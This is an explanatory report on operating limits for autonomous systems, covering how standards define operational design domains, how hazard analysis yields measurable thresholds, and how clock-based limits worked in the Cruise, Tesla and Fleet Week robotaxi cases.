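# Operating limits for autonomous systems: fixed schedules and sensed conditions

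## What an operating envelope is and how it can be bounded

An operating envelope is the set of limits within which an autonomous system may work. The system can be a driverless taxi, an uncrewed cargo ship, a warehouse robot or a software agent that restarts servers. Its limits can concern places, speeds, hours, weather or the state of the machine. Time-based limits follow the clock or the calendar, so anyone can know in advance when they apply ("10 p.m. to 6 a.m."). Condition-based limits apply when a measured, forecast or reported state crosses a threshold ("not in heavy fog").

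### Why approval covers stated circumstances

A developer can rarely show that an autonomous system is safe everywhere and at all times. Hawkins gives two reasons in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance for car makers from a safety programme at the University of York. The first is that the system may perceive poorly in some conditions, such as when bright sun strikes its cameras at an oblique angle. The second is physical, since water or ice on the road can greatly lengthen the stopping distance, however well the software drives. If a company has tested its vehicle only on dry roads in daylight, there is little evidence to support approving it for other conditions.

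Once the limits are written down, Hawkins wants the developer to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely inside them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of low risk. Detection is easy to overlook, but a limit gives no protection if the vehicle can cross it without detecting it. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe even inside the limits, the remedy is to add restrictions until the evidence covers the conditions that remain.

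### The operational design domain

For road vehicles, the standard term is the operational design domain, or ODD. It comes from J3016, the document in which the engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces J3016's definition of the ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". A note gives examples of these conditions, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

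ODDs vary widely between products. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle testing, contrasts a low-speed shuttle that runs on predefined city routes among pedestrians and cyclists with a motorway system that works only on four-lane divided roads in dry conditions. Only Level 5, the top of SAE's scale, has an unlimited ODD.

*Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, sets out a format for defining an ODD. It sorts the conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, signs), environmental conditions (weather, particles in the air, light, data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Two of its rules cover what an ODD leaves unspecified. First, naming a broad attribute includes everything beneath it, so an ODD that lists "rainfall" without a limit includes cloudbursts. If the system can handle only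 light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour in the standard's example, the ODD has to give that figure. Second, everything inside a named map zone is permitted unless the text excludes it. Omitting a limit or exclusion therefore widens the ODD, though a cautious reader might assume the opposite.

ISO also distinguishes the ODD from two related concepts. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in which someone wants to use the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. If a town where it snows every January buys a shuttle designed for bare roads, snow is in the town's target domain but outside the shuttle's ODD. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every occurrence in the target domain. It therefore calls for an objective boundary between the ODD and the target domain, and a fallback manoeuvre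 for when the vehicle reaches that boundary.

An operating envelope is broader than an ODD of this sort, which mostly covers conditions outside the vehicle. The envelope also includes the vehicle's internal condition, because a failing sensor can make a trip as dangerous as fog can. ISO deals with internal condition in an annex, under the separate name "operational design conditions", and leaves the role of the human driver or dispatcher out of the definition. The envelope includes that role too, along with any operational restriction a regulator adds to a permit, such as closing certain roads to a vehicle whose ODD includes them.

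### Ships, railways and process plants

Shipping has gone furthest in putting people inside the definition. Fjørtoft and Rødseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, started from SAE's ODD and adapted it to vessels that will nearly always have some human supervision, because they cost so much and can do so much damage. They treat the envelope, O, as a set of pairs (s, e), where s is a state the ship can be in and e is an event that can happen in that state, including technical failures that the designers anticipate. "Coastal passage at night" with "small boat crossing ahead" would be one such pair. The designer then divides O by responsibility:

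- pairs that the automation handles alone;
- pairs that a human operator must supervise or carry out;
- pairs that the automation may attempt, with the operator stepping in if it finds no safe solution.

Fallback states, for events that carry the ship out of O, lie outside the set.

The International Maritime Organization's non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in 2026, uses both terms. The "operational envelope" describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship, while each autonomous or remotely operated system aboard has its own ODD. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship stays within its envelope, the code calls that a degraded state. For example, spray might obscure a camera's view while radar and a remote operator continue to work. The code also counts component failures as part of an ODD, which ISO does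 not do for cars, so anyone comparing a ship's documents with a car's has to check which meaning of "ODD" each uses.

Railways have borrowed from both. Urban metros have run automatically for more than 50 years, but in closed surroundings. On open lines, a train can meet obstacles on the track and poor visibility, as Louhichi and Sassi (2023) point out in *New definition and specification of Operational Design Condition for autonomous railway system*. They argue that an ODD alone cannot guarantee safe use, because even in permitted weather the system may misperceive its surroundings or a person may misunderstand the system. Their "operational design condition" therefore adds the capabilities of the machine and of the people to the ODD, which makes it similar to the ships' envelope.

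The road standard does not carry over directly to rail. Greiner-Fuchs and Cichon (2024), in *A Framework to Define Operational Design Domains for Automated Train Operations*, found no equivalent rail taxonomy and set out to build one. A train cannot swerve, and its braking distance is so long that on-board sensors help mainly when it runs slowly enough to stop within their range.

Process plants also use operating envelopes. The US rule for plants that handle dangerous chemicals, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, requires employers to record "safe upper and lower limits" for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of deviating from them. Written procedures must then give the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Many plants set an operating limit inside the safe limit, so that operators have time to act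 before the safe limit is reached. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* lists failure to state the two limits separately as one of five common problems that auditors find. The value at which an autonomous system must act is called the trigger threshold, and engineers likewise set it with a margin before the unsafe value.

### The four parts of a limit

A usable limit in any of these fields has four parts: a variable, a threshold, an action to take when the threshold is crossed, and a person or system that checks whether it has been crossed. ISO gives the example of a vehicle that may travel at up to 70 km/h when no rain is falling and 40 km/h in rain. The variable is rainfall, the threshold is any rain, the action is to lower the maximum speed, and the checker is either the driving system or a human dispatcher.

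Limits that cause trouble tend to lack one of the parts. "No operation in bad weather" has an action, but no variable that two people would measure the same way. "No operation above 4 mm of rain an hour" adds that variable but doesn't specify whose rain gauge to use. ISO requires an objective measurement for every attribute and expects the system or the dispatcher to be able to compare the ODD with current conditions. But the standard's scope excludes detailed monitoring requirements, so an ODD can comply even if it barely specifies the fourth part.

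A hypothetical delivery robot shows how the split works. It carries parcels along the pavements of a small town at walking pace, and a remote operator monitors a dozen like it. All figures are illustrative.

| Variable | Threshold | Action on crossing it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of day | 21:00, until 07:00 | Be back at the depot by 21:00; refuse deliveries that would run later | Scheduling software |
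| Date | 1 December to the end of February | Leave the riverside path out of every route | Route planner |
| Time since last sensor cleaning | 4 hours | Finish the current delivery, then return | The robot's own timer |
| Permit date | 30 June 2027 | Stay in the depot until the town renews the permit | Operations manager |
| Rainfall | 4 mm an hour, averaged over 5 minutes | Pull in at the nearest marked waiting place | Rain sensor on the robot |
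| Battery charge | 25% | Return to the depot | Battery controller |
| Street-closure notice | Any notice that covers the route | Take another route, or wait | Remote operator |

The battery row sets a threshold of 25%. The robot never works more than 2 km from the depot and uses about 5% of its charge per kilometre, so it needs at most about 10% to return. That leaves about 15 percentage points for hills, cold and detours. The action in the first row matters because a rule to simply stop at 21:00 would leave a robot in the middle of a delivery standing on the pavement with the parcel.

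The minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a safe stop, that a vehicle reaches when it cannot continue its trip. ISO calls the movement that brings the vehicle to that state a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A runtime monitor is a component that checks during operation whether the system is still inside its limits. It has to predict when the system is about to cross a limit, as well as detect when it already has, because a vehicle needs time to slow down or hand over control.

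### Kinds of time-based and condition-based limit

The first four rows of the table are time-based limits, which differ in whether and when they repeat. A limit on the hour of day repeats every 24 hours, as in the night-hours permit that Cruise, a driverless-taxi company, once held. A seasonal limit repeats every year. A limit on length of operation starts from an event, such as a cleaning or a departure, and resets when the event recurs. An expiry date comes once, and the activity then stops unless somebody renews the permission. Under the chemical-plant rule in eCFR, for example, a permit for welding or cutting near a hazardous process must state the date or dates on which the work may take place.

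In most of these cases, time is an easily checked proxy for the hazard itself. The hour stands in for darkness or crowds, and the winter months stand in for ice. Four hours since the last cleaning stands in for a dirty lens, and that limit applies to the robot whether or not its lens is dirty.

Condition-based limits differ mainly in where the information comes from. Limits on the environment depend on measurements of the surroundings, such as rain for the robot, or wind speed and wave height for a ship, whose maximum values IMO expects in the design documents of the ship's systems. Limits on the system's own health depend on self-diagnosis, and they can change other limits. Louhichi and Sassi cite an earlier proposal for a "restricted" ODD, which changes as parts of the system degrade while the original ODD stays fixed. For example, the delivery robot might keep working with a broken headlamp,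 but only by day.

Limits of the last kind depend on outside reports, such as a forecast, a closure notice or a dispatcher's instruction. They let a system respond to conditions its own sensors cannot detect, but they rely on a working connection. Connectivity therefore needs a limit too, and IMO includes coverage in the ship's envelope along with geographic area and traffic.

Some limits belong to neither family. A geofence, a map boundary that a vehicle is programmed not to cross, applies at all hours and in all weather, as does a flat speed cap. In practice, these limits are combined with the others. Standardland's *ODD*, an online glossary entry, describes a vehicle that may operate only within a defined area, during daylight, and at no more than 25 mph.

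The SAE definition lists time of day alongside environmental restrictions, so it is normal for an envelope to combine clock and weather limits. A single limit can also combine the two, as in ISO's permitted boundary of "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall", which requires a rain sensor and a timer. That standard treats time as a qualifier on other attributes rather than as one of its three top-level classes, and it places darkness under illumination. The glossary's "daylight" could therefore mean a fixed timetable, a table of sunset times or a light sensor reading, and these would give different results on a stormy December afternoon.

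## Working out which conditions make operation unsafe

The first task in writing an operating envelope is to trace each hazard to a measurable variable. "The vehicle hits a pedestrian" is a hazard, but engineers cannot set a threshold on it. They have to identify the conditions that make the collision likely, and then the quantity through which those conditions raise the risk. If they stop at "darkness" or "bad weather", the limit will forbid some safe operation and permit some that is unsafe.

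### The search for triggering conditions

For road vehicles, the standard method comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It covers dangerous behaviour that occurs even though no part has failed, which ISO attributes to "functional insufficiencies". These can be gaps in the specification, such as an uncommon road sign that the designers left out, or technical limitations, such as a sensor with a short range. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults.

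An insufficiency causes no harm until a triggering condition, a circumstance in the traffic or surroundings, activates it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. On a straight road, the car keeps its distance. On a curve, the radar works as built but detects a slower car late, so the cruise control brakes too late to avoid a collision.

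The clauses of the standard put the work in this order:

1. Specify what the system does and under which conditions.
2. Identify the hazards, evaluate their risk, and set a criterion for the risk that may remain, such as an accident rate taken from traffic statistics.
3. Look for potential insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them.
4. Estimate whether the system's response to each condition is acceptable.
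5. Where it isn't, change the system, restrict its function or hand over control.
6. Test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones.
7. Decide on release, and keep monitoring the system in service.

The process introduces operating limits at step 5. The specification is then revised to include the restricted function, so the operational design domain (ODD) from step 1 is only a first draft.

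Conrad and Schildbach worked through the early steps for a trajectory planner, the software that computes a car's path. Their planner is for German motorways and plans 6 seconds ahead. They started from two hazards, leaving the lane and hitting something, and used several ISO-recommended search methods. They went through the ODD, examined the algorithm, considered extreme parameter values, and brainstormed about locations and road signs. They found 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 insufficiencies.

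On stretches of motorway with no speed limit, the car may be going too fast to stop in time if a queue is standing just beyond the planner's 6-second horizon and the car cannot steer around it. The queue is the triggering condition, the short horizon is the insufficiency, and speed is the variable to limit.

For many of the conditions they took from the literature, Conrad and Schildbach could not tell whether the planner or some other component would be affected, and they left that to simulation or road tests. Such lists may also be incomplete. Wan found no mature method for identifying triggering conditions systematically in a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance* (2025). Simulation can help find conditions that a team has not thought of. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to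 Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), software generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages. If a layout makes the navigation software violate a safety boundary, the framework flags it as a previously unknown unsafe scenario.

### What a systems-theoretic analysis adds

One method that ISO 21448 recommends for step 3 is systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson introduced. An analyst draws the system as a set of controllers, actuators, sensors and processes, then considers how each command between them could be unsafe. The analyst checks four possibilities: the command is missing, it is wrong, it comes too early or too late, or it lasts too long or not long enough.

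In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) tried this on a driverless vehicle that a remote operator can also steer. They chose a single hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, which the vehicle could cause by failing to brake to a standstill or by turning out of its lane towards someone nearby. From these two behaviours they derived 14 unsafe control actions. They then wrote "loss scenarios" explaining how each action could come about, and looked in them for triggering conditions.

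For example, a vehicle might fail to stop for a pedestrian because the planner issued the braking trajectory too late. The planner was late because the camera detected the pedestrian late, and the camera was late because the sun was low behind the pedestrian. The analyst can then write a limit on sun angle and trace it back to the hazard it is meant to control.

The analysis also covers timing and communication, which a checklist of weather and road types would miss. A correct command can still arrive too late, even in perfect weather. In the vehicle that Graubohm and colleagues modelled, remote control was an important potential source of unsafe commands, although they left the operator's errors out of the detailed analysis. Such a vehicle could need a limit on radio link delay as much as it needs one on rainfall.

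STPA doesn't supply the initial list of hazards, however, and Graubohm and colleagues criticise several publications for suggesting that it does. Any hazard missing from that list is also missing from the analysis. If the team had forgotten that a vehicle can swerve towards a pedestrian, they would have found none of the conditions that cause the swerve.

### From a condition to the variable behind it

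A triggering condition such as "fog" still needs a unit of measurement. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, show one way to provide such units for a self-parking car. They start with the hazard of hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object. They then use a fault tree, a diagram that breaks an event down into its possible causes, to identify operating conditions, and define each condition as an attribute with a scale. Lighting is measured in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, and fog in metres of visibility. Fog has five classes, and the densest covers visibility below 60 m.

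These scales make a threshold possible but don't say where it should lie. For a vehicle that has to stop for an obstacle, elementary mechanics does. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, which its sensors detect at distance d. During the reaction time t it covers v·t before the brakes act. Braking at a constant rate a, it then needs another v²/(2a) to stop. It therefore avoids the obstacle only if

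v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving this quadratic for v gives the highest speed from which the vehicle can still stop:

v_max = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

For a vehicle with a reaction time of 0.5 s, braking at 4 m/s² and a detection range of 60 m, the square root is √30.25 = 5.5, so v_max = 4 × (5.5 − 0.5) = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. The vehicle travels 10 m before braking begins and 50 m while braking. With a range of 30 m, the square root is about 3.905 and v_max is about 13.6 m/s, or 49 km/h. Halving the range cuts the permitted speed by only about a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

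Night and fog affect the inequality only by shortening d, so for this hazard they are proxies for the limiting variable, detection range. The proxies can be wrong in both directions. On a well-lit street at midnight, d may still be 60 m, whereas low sun in the middle of a clear winter day might cut it to 30 m. A vehicle with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, may detect obstacles about as far away in the dark as in daylight, in which case a ban on night operation would restrict it without helping it stop in time.

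Detection range also depends on the object. A camera may pick out a lorry at 150 m and a child in dark clothing at 40 m, so d has to be the range for the hardest-to-detect object the vehicle must stop for. The calculation assumes this object stands still, and it leaves no margin for sensor error. If the object is an oncoming car, both vehicles close the distance, so the permitted speed is lower.

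A developer can write such a limit directly into the ODD. ISO 21448 includes the system's own state in the ODD, with vehicle speed and sensing capability as examples. Conrad and Schildbach cap their planner's speed at 130 km/h, citing the limited forward view of the car's sensors.

### Conditions in combination

Rain at night is worse than rain or darkness alone because it affects two variables in the inequality. Darkness shortens d, and rain reduces a because wet tyres grip less. For illustration, suppose that rain halves the braking rate to 2 m/s², darkness halves the detection range, and the reaction time stays at 0.5 s.

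| Conditions | Braking rate a | Detection range d | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 4 m/s² | 60 m | 20.0 m/s (72 km/h) |
| Dry, night | 4 m/s² | 30 m | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| Rain, day | 2 m/s² | 60 m | 14.5 m/s (52 km/h) |
| Rain, night | 2 m/s² | 30 m | 10.0 m/s (36 km/h) |
| Rain, night, with glare from the wet road | 2 m/s² | 20 m | 8.0 m/s (29 km/h) |

A developer who sets limits one variable at a time would get 52 km/h for rain and 49 km/h for night. On a rainy night the vehicle would obey both by driving at 49 km/h. It would then need about 53 m to stop but would detect the obstacle only at 30 m, so it would hit it at roughly 35 km/h. Rain and darkness can also act together on the same variable, as in the last row, because headlights reflect off a wet road. In that case, even a calculation that combines the separate effects is too optimistic.

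The same gap appears in the initial ODD that Conrad and Schildbach set for their motorway planner. It sets separate limits for speed and friction, permitting speeds up to 130 km/h and friction values down to 0.15, which is close to that of ice. At that friction, a car can brake at no more than about 1.5 m/s². It could therefore stop within the planner's 6-second horizon only from about 32 km/h or less, although the ODD permits four times that speed on the same surface.

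Testing every combination is rarely feasible. With ten parameters, each at its highest or lowest value, there are 1,024 combinations, and the number doubles with each further parameter. Conrad and Schildbach call the full set intractable and propose simulating extreme values in pairs, with everything else at normal or default values. Ten parameters give only 180 pairs. They expected trouble, for example, from the strongest side wind on the steepest banked curve, and from the lowest friction with the softest tyres. This method can miss a hazard that arises only when three extremes occur together, such as rain, darkness and worn tyres.

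An algorithm can also find the combinations. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fed simulation results for the parking system into decision trees, which learn rules of the form "if lighting is below this and speed above that, the conditions are outside the ODD". The rules combine lighting, visibility, sun angle, speed and rain, but as printed they conflict. At 60 km/h in light rain, with the other variables in the stated ranges, one rule puts the car outside the ODD and another puts it inside. An engineer would have to resolve such conflicts before using the rules as limits.

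### Deriving operating conditions from data

For some systems, experts cannot write down the permitted combinations of operating conditions. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds the operational design domain (ODD) from records of past operation. Each record is a point whose coordinates are the values of the operating variables, such as altitude and speed, at one moment.

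The method puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every recorded point. For a single variable x and a recorded value xᵢ, the height of the bump is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

This is 1 at the recorded value and falls towards 0 further away. The width σᵢ depends on the neighbours. Where records lie close together the bumps are wide enough to bridge the gaps, and isolated records get narrow ones. A combined score then measures how well the records support any new condition:

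α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two nearby records contribute 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A condition belongs to the ODD when its score reaches a threshold. The developer decides what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and sets the threshold using records held back for calibration. If there are records of conditions known to be outside the ODD, the algorithm narrows the most influential bumps until the score at each of those points is low enough.

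Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a future collision-avoidance system for aircraft, one for vertical and one for horizontal manoeuvres. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. Researchers had already defined the correct ODD for both parts, so the team could check the result against it with a million sample conditions each.

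Over 99% of the conditions that the method admitted were inside the known ODD. If it had admitted every sample, the figure would have been 79% for the vertical part and 74% for the horizontal part. But at the threshold for a 10% exclusion budget, the derived ODD included only 59% of the valid samples for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records did not cover large parts of the permitted range. An operator using such an ODD would seldom go outside the known limits, but would miss a good deal of safe operation.

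In a second experiment, the researchers excluded all records in which two aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. A small height difference is harmless when the aircraft are minutes apart, and so is a short time when one flies far above the other. Because each value is acceptable alone, separate ranges for the two variables would admit the whole excluded region. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the remaining records, wrongly admitted 54.7% of test points in that region. The kernel method admitted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was also given the excluded records as counter-examples.

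The method was less reliable with more variables and less data. In an artificial test with five variables and 1,000 records, a fixed threshold of 0.5 admitted 86% of the conditions that should have been excluded. Calibrating the threshold largely fixed this, so calibration is a necessary step for developers.

A more basic weakness, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It will include thick fog if a fleet has driven through it for a year and been lucky, and it will leave out safe conditions the fleet never met. Christensen and colleagues also haven't tested how the method performs when labels are wrong or when conditions shift between development and use. They present it as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, which seems right. The method can outline the conditions a fleet has experienced more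 tightly than separate ranges can, but hazard analysis is still needed to remove the dangerous ones.

### Where a learned model has limits of its own

Many autonomous systems detect objects with a model trained on examples, and the model's weak points may not correspond to any variable in the ODD. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe this mismatch by comparing the ODD with the part of it that the model covers. The model does not cover some conditions in the ODD because the training data contained too few examples of them, such as a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few images. Within the part it covers, the model can also fail to learn the right response despite adequate data.

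A rainfall limit makes sense for tyres, but it can be a poor proxy for whether a pedestrian detector works safely. Suppose a developer trained the detector on plenty of data from rain by day but very little from rain at dusk. It might work well in 6 mm of rain an hour at noon and miss people in 1 mm an hour at nightfall, when wet asphalt reflects the headlights. A limit of 4 mm an hour would allow the dangerous nightfall driving while forbidding the safe driving at noon.

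The same applies to the change from day to night. Hodge and colleagues use it as an example of covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the correct answers stay the same. A pedestrian in the dark should still be identified as a pedestrian, but the contrast and brightness of the image no longer resemble the training pictures. They also point out that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect, so examples are likely to be scarcest for the conditions in which a limit matters most.

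A developer can reduce the mismatch by measuring the variable closest to the hazard with the actual model running. For the stopping problem, that means placing test dummies on a track and recording the distance d at which the detector first reports them in rain, in darkness, and in both together. Unlike rain gauge readings, these values of d reflect the model's weaknesses in the conditions tested. They hold only for the version tested, because retraining can change those weaknesses without changing the rainfall limit in the ODD.

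## Writing limits by the clock and the calendar

A police officer at the roadside can easily check the time, but not a detection range measured on a test track. However, the time is only a proxy for the hazard, which the detection range follows more closely. The hour can stand in for darkness, crowds, heavy traffic, a tired operator, an unstaffed control room or a lack of evidence about the excluded hours.

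### What the wording has to settle

An engineer who programs "10 p.m. to 6 a.m." into a fleet has to decide, among other things, which clock the vehicles follow. Computers often keep time in UTC, the world reference time, which doesn't shift with the seasons. In San Francisco, 10 p.m. is 05:00 UTC in summer and 06:00 UTC in winter. If the engineer stores the summer UTC times, the cars will run from 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. local time once the clocks go back. It is safer to store the local time and the name of the time zone, and have the software convert them to UTC every day.

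The eight-hour overnight window lasts nine hours on the autumn night when US clocks go back from 2 a.m. to 1 a.m., and seven hours on the spring night when they go forward. The extra hour hardly matters on quiet streets, but it can matter for a limit on length of operation, so the software has to count elapsed hours rather than subtract one clock reading from another. A truck driver who starts 11 hours of driving at 10 p.m. on that autumn night has to stop at 8 a.m., not 9 a.m.

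A window that crosses midnight also needs to state the day it starts and the day it ends. "Fridays, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m." could include 2 a.m. on Friday or 2 a.m. on Saturday, whereas "from 10 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Saturday" has only one meaning.

The limit must also name the activity it restricts. Cruise needed two approvals for its driverless taxis in San Francisco, and both set hours of 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. The state's vehicle regulator, California DMV (2021), allowed the cars to operate on public roads during those hours. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers, allowed passenger service during them. An empty car returning to the depot at 6:10 a.m. would therefore breach the DMV's limit but not the CPUC's.

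The CPUC's permit contains no rule for a trip still under way at the 6 a.m. closing time, so the cautious reading is that every trip must be over by then. Suppose a car needs up to 10 minutes to reach a passenger, 5 minutes for boarding, 35 minutes for the longest trip and 15 minutes to return to the depot. It has to accept its last request by 4:55 to be off the road by 6:00, or by 5:10 if only the passenger service has to end by 6:00. Both cutoffs should be somewhat earlier to allow for delays.

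A regulator can instead let trips finish if they began before closing time. Such a rule needs a final cut-off, say 6:30, or a long trip in a traffic jam could run well into the morning rush the limit was meant to avoid.

### Cruise's night permit

In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission issued Cruise the state's first permit to carry paying passengers with no driver in the car. It covered 30 electric cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. daily. The cars could not carry passengers in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

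CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) describes the permitted times as "lower-traffic, overnight hours" and lists them among the facts that limited the risk, along with the low speed, the weather exclusions and a service area without active heavy-rail crossings. The commission was mainly worried about passengers getting in and out. San Francisco's transport agencies had complained that Cruise's cars stopped in the traffic lane to pick people up, which leaves passengers walking between the car and the kerb. The commission considered this risk materially different in busy traffic, so for this hazard the hour served as a proxy for the amount of passing traffic.

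The window also reflected how little anyone knew about the vehicles' safety. Autonomous vehicles had driven fewer than 2 million miles in the commission's pilot passenger programmes, and Cruise accounted for less than 1% of that. CPUC staff said this was too little experience to describe the net effect on safety. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance wanted the commission to refuse the permit until there was more data, but the commission answered that its rules set no minimum mileage for approval.

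A restricted service still produces data quickly. If 30 cars average 10 mph for eight hours a night, they cover 2,400 miles a night and pass 20,000 miles in nine nights. But because the cars drive only at night, the data provides a good deal of evidence about picking up passengers at 2 a.m. and very little about doing it at 5 p.m., when cyclists, buses and delivery vans compete for the same kerb. A company that wants to extend its hours therefore needs some evidence from outside its current hours, for example from tests with a safety driver on board.

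The clock was also a rough measure of traffic. The window covered midnight on New Year's Eve, when the streets are full, and excluded 7 a.m. on New Year's Day, when they are nearly empty. The restriction to night hours did not apply to driverless cars in general. California DMV approved Cruise's window in a 2021 announcement that also approved Waymo's cars for roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph and listed no hours for them.

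The permit also had a calendar limit, an expiry date of 2 June 2024. Regulators extended the hours and then suspended the service before that date. An expiry date is useful where evidence becomes outdated, because the company has to make its case again even if nobody has noticed a problem.

Any change to Cruise's hours required a revised safety plan and the commission's approval. Cruise and several of its supporters asked the commission to drop that requirement for changes to the ODD, but the commission refused. The state's newer vehicle rules, in California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, are just as strict. To modify the days or hours on its permit, a manufacturer of ordinary cars must file an amended application with an updated safety case and at least 25,000 miles of testing across the intended ODD. The manufacturer can raise a car's top speed by as much as 15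 mph without such an amendment. This difference is strange because braking distance grows much faster than speed, though adding an hour of the day can introduce many unfamiliar conditions at once.

### Tesla's closing time in Austin

Cruise was allowed to work only at night, while Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, have to stop during the night. Potter reports in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that the service began in June 2025 with hours of 6 a.m. to midnight, and that Tesla later moved the closing time to 10 p.m. in all its markets. On 3 October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the Austin service would run until 11 p.m.

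Musk attributed the remaining limit to the difficulty of seeing pets at night: "Literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Tesla relies on cameras, which distinguish objects by their contrast with the background, and a grey animal on a poorly lit grey road has almost none. Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar, which don't depend on visible light. Musk says cameras can see very well in the dark with the right processing, but Potter takes this as a claim about what the software might achieve, not how the Austin cars perform now.

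If darkness is the hazard, an 11 p.m. closing time is an odd way to control it, because it only limits exposure, the hours the cars spend driving in the dark. The service still runs for hours after sunset every day of the year, and a kitten is as hard to see at 10:30 as at 11:30. The earlier the sun sets, the more exposure the closing time allows.

The usual formula for sunset times gives the angle H through which the Earth turns between solar noon, when the sun is highest, and sunset:

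cos H = (sin(−0.83°) − sin φ · sin δ) / (cos φ · cos δ)

Here φ is the latitude, 30.27° for Austin, and δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator, which is +23.44° on 21 June and −23.44° on 21 December. The −0.83° allows for the width of the sun's disc and the bending of its light in the air. For June, H is about 105.7°. The Earth turns 15° an hour, so sunset follows solar noon by 7 hours 3 minutes. For December, H is about 76.4°, so sunset follows solar noon by 5 hours 6 minutes. Solar noon in Austin is at about 1:33 p.m. daylight saving time on 21 June and at 12:29 p.m. on 21 December.

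| | 21 June | 21 December |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset | 8:36 p.m. | 5:35 p.m. |
| Dark service with a 10 p.m. closing time | 1 h 24 min | 4 h 25 min |
| Dark service with an 11 p.m. closing time | 2 h 24 min | 5 h 25 min |
| Dark service with a midnight closing time | 3 h 24 min | 6 h 25 min |

With the same 11 p.m. limit, each car drives in the dark for well over twice as long on a December evening as on a June one. Even the 10 p.m. limit in December allows more driving in the dark than the original midnight limit did in June. If darkness is counted from the end of twilight, roughly 27 minutes after sunset, every entry shrinks by about the same amount and the seasonal ratio grows slightly. If the service still opens at 6 a.m., mornings add about half an hour of darkness before sunrise in June and nearly an hour and a half in December, which widens the gap.

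On 3 October the sun set at about 7:14 p.m., so Tesla's extra hour raised that evening's service after sunset from 2 hours 46 minutes to 3 hours 46 minutes. By 21 December, earlier sunsets add another 1 hour 39 minutes without an announcement or a change to the limit. An hour of that comes on 1 November, when the clocks go back.

Tesla could keep exposure to dark driving steady through the year without adding a sensor. Sunset times are known years ahead, so a rule such as "close 2 hours 24 minutes after sunset" is still a time-based limit. Service would close at 11 p.m. on 21 June and at 7:59 p.m. on 21 December. Customers would find the changing times harder to remember, and the company would lose three hours of evening trade in midwinter. The same closing time would also apply to floodlit avenues and unlit lanes. But if the aim is to limit dark driving until the cameras improve, this rule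 would do that much more evenly than a fixed closing time.

### Crowds and staffing

San Francisco's Fleet Week, an annual event with navy ships and an air show, draws large crowds to the northern waterfront. For the 2026 event, the city's transport agency closed the area to robotaxis from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Friday, Saturday and Sunday, according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. The geofence included Fisherman's Wharf, Aquatic Park and Fort Mason, and extended inland along several streets.

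The agency's stated aims were to avoid congestion and keep pedestrians safe. Taxis and ride-hailing cars with human drivers could still enter, though they take up as much of the road as robotaxis do. Robotaxis differ in how they respond when a crowd blocks their way. City officials and transport advocates said that after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, several robotaxis stalled in traffic lanes, shuttle buses were stuck in the same jam, and some of the robotaxis reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks took hours to reach the robotaxis. The hours of the Fleet Week closure were a proxy for crowds dense enough to cause the same problems again.

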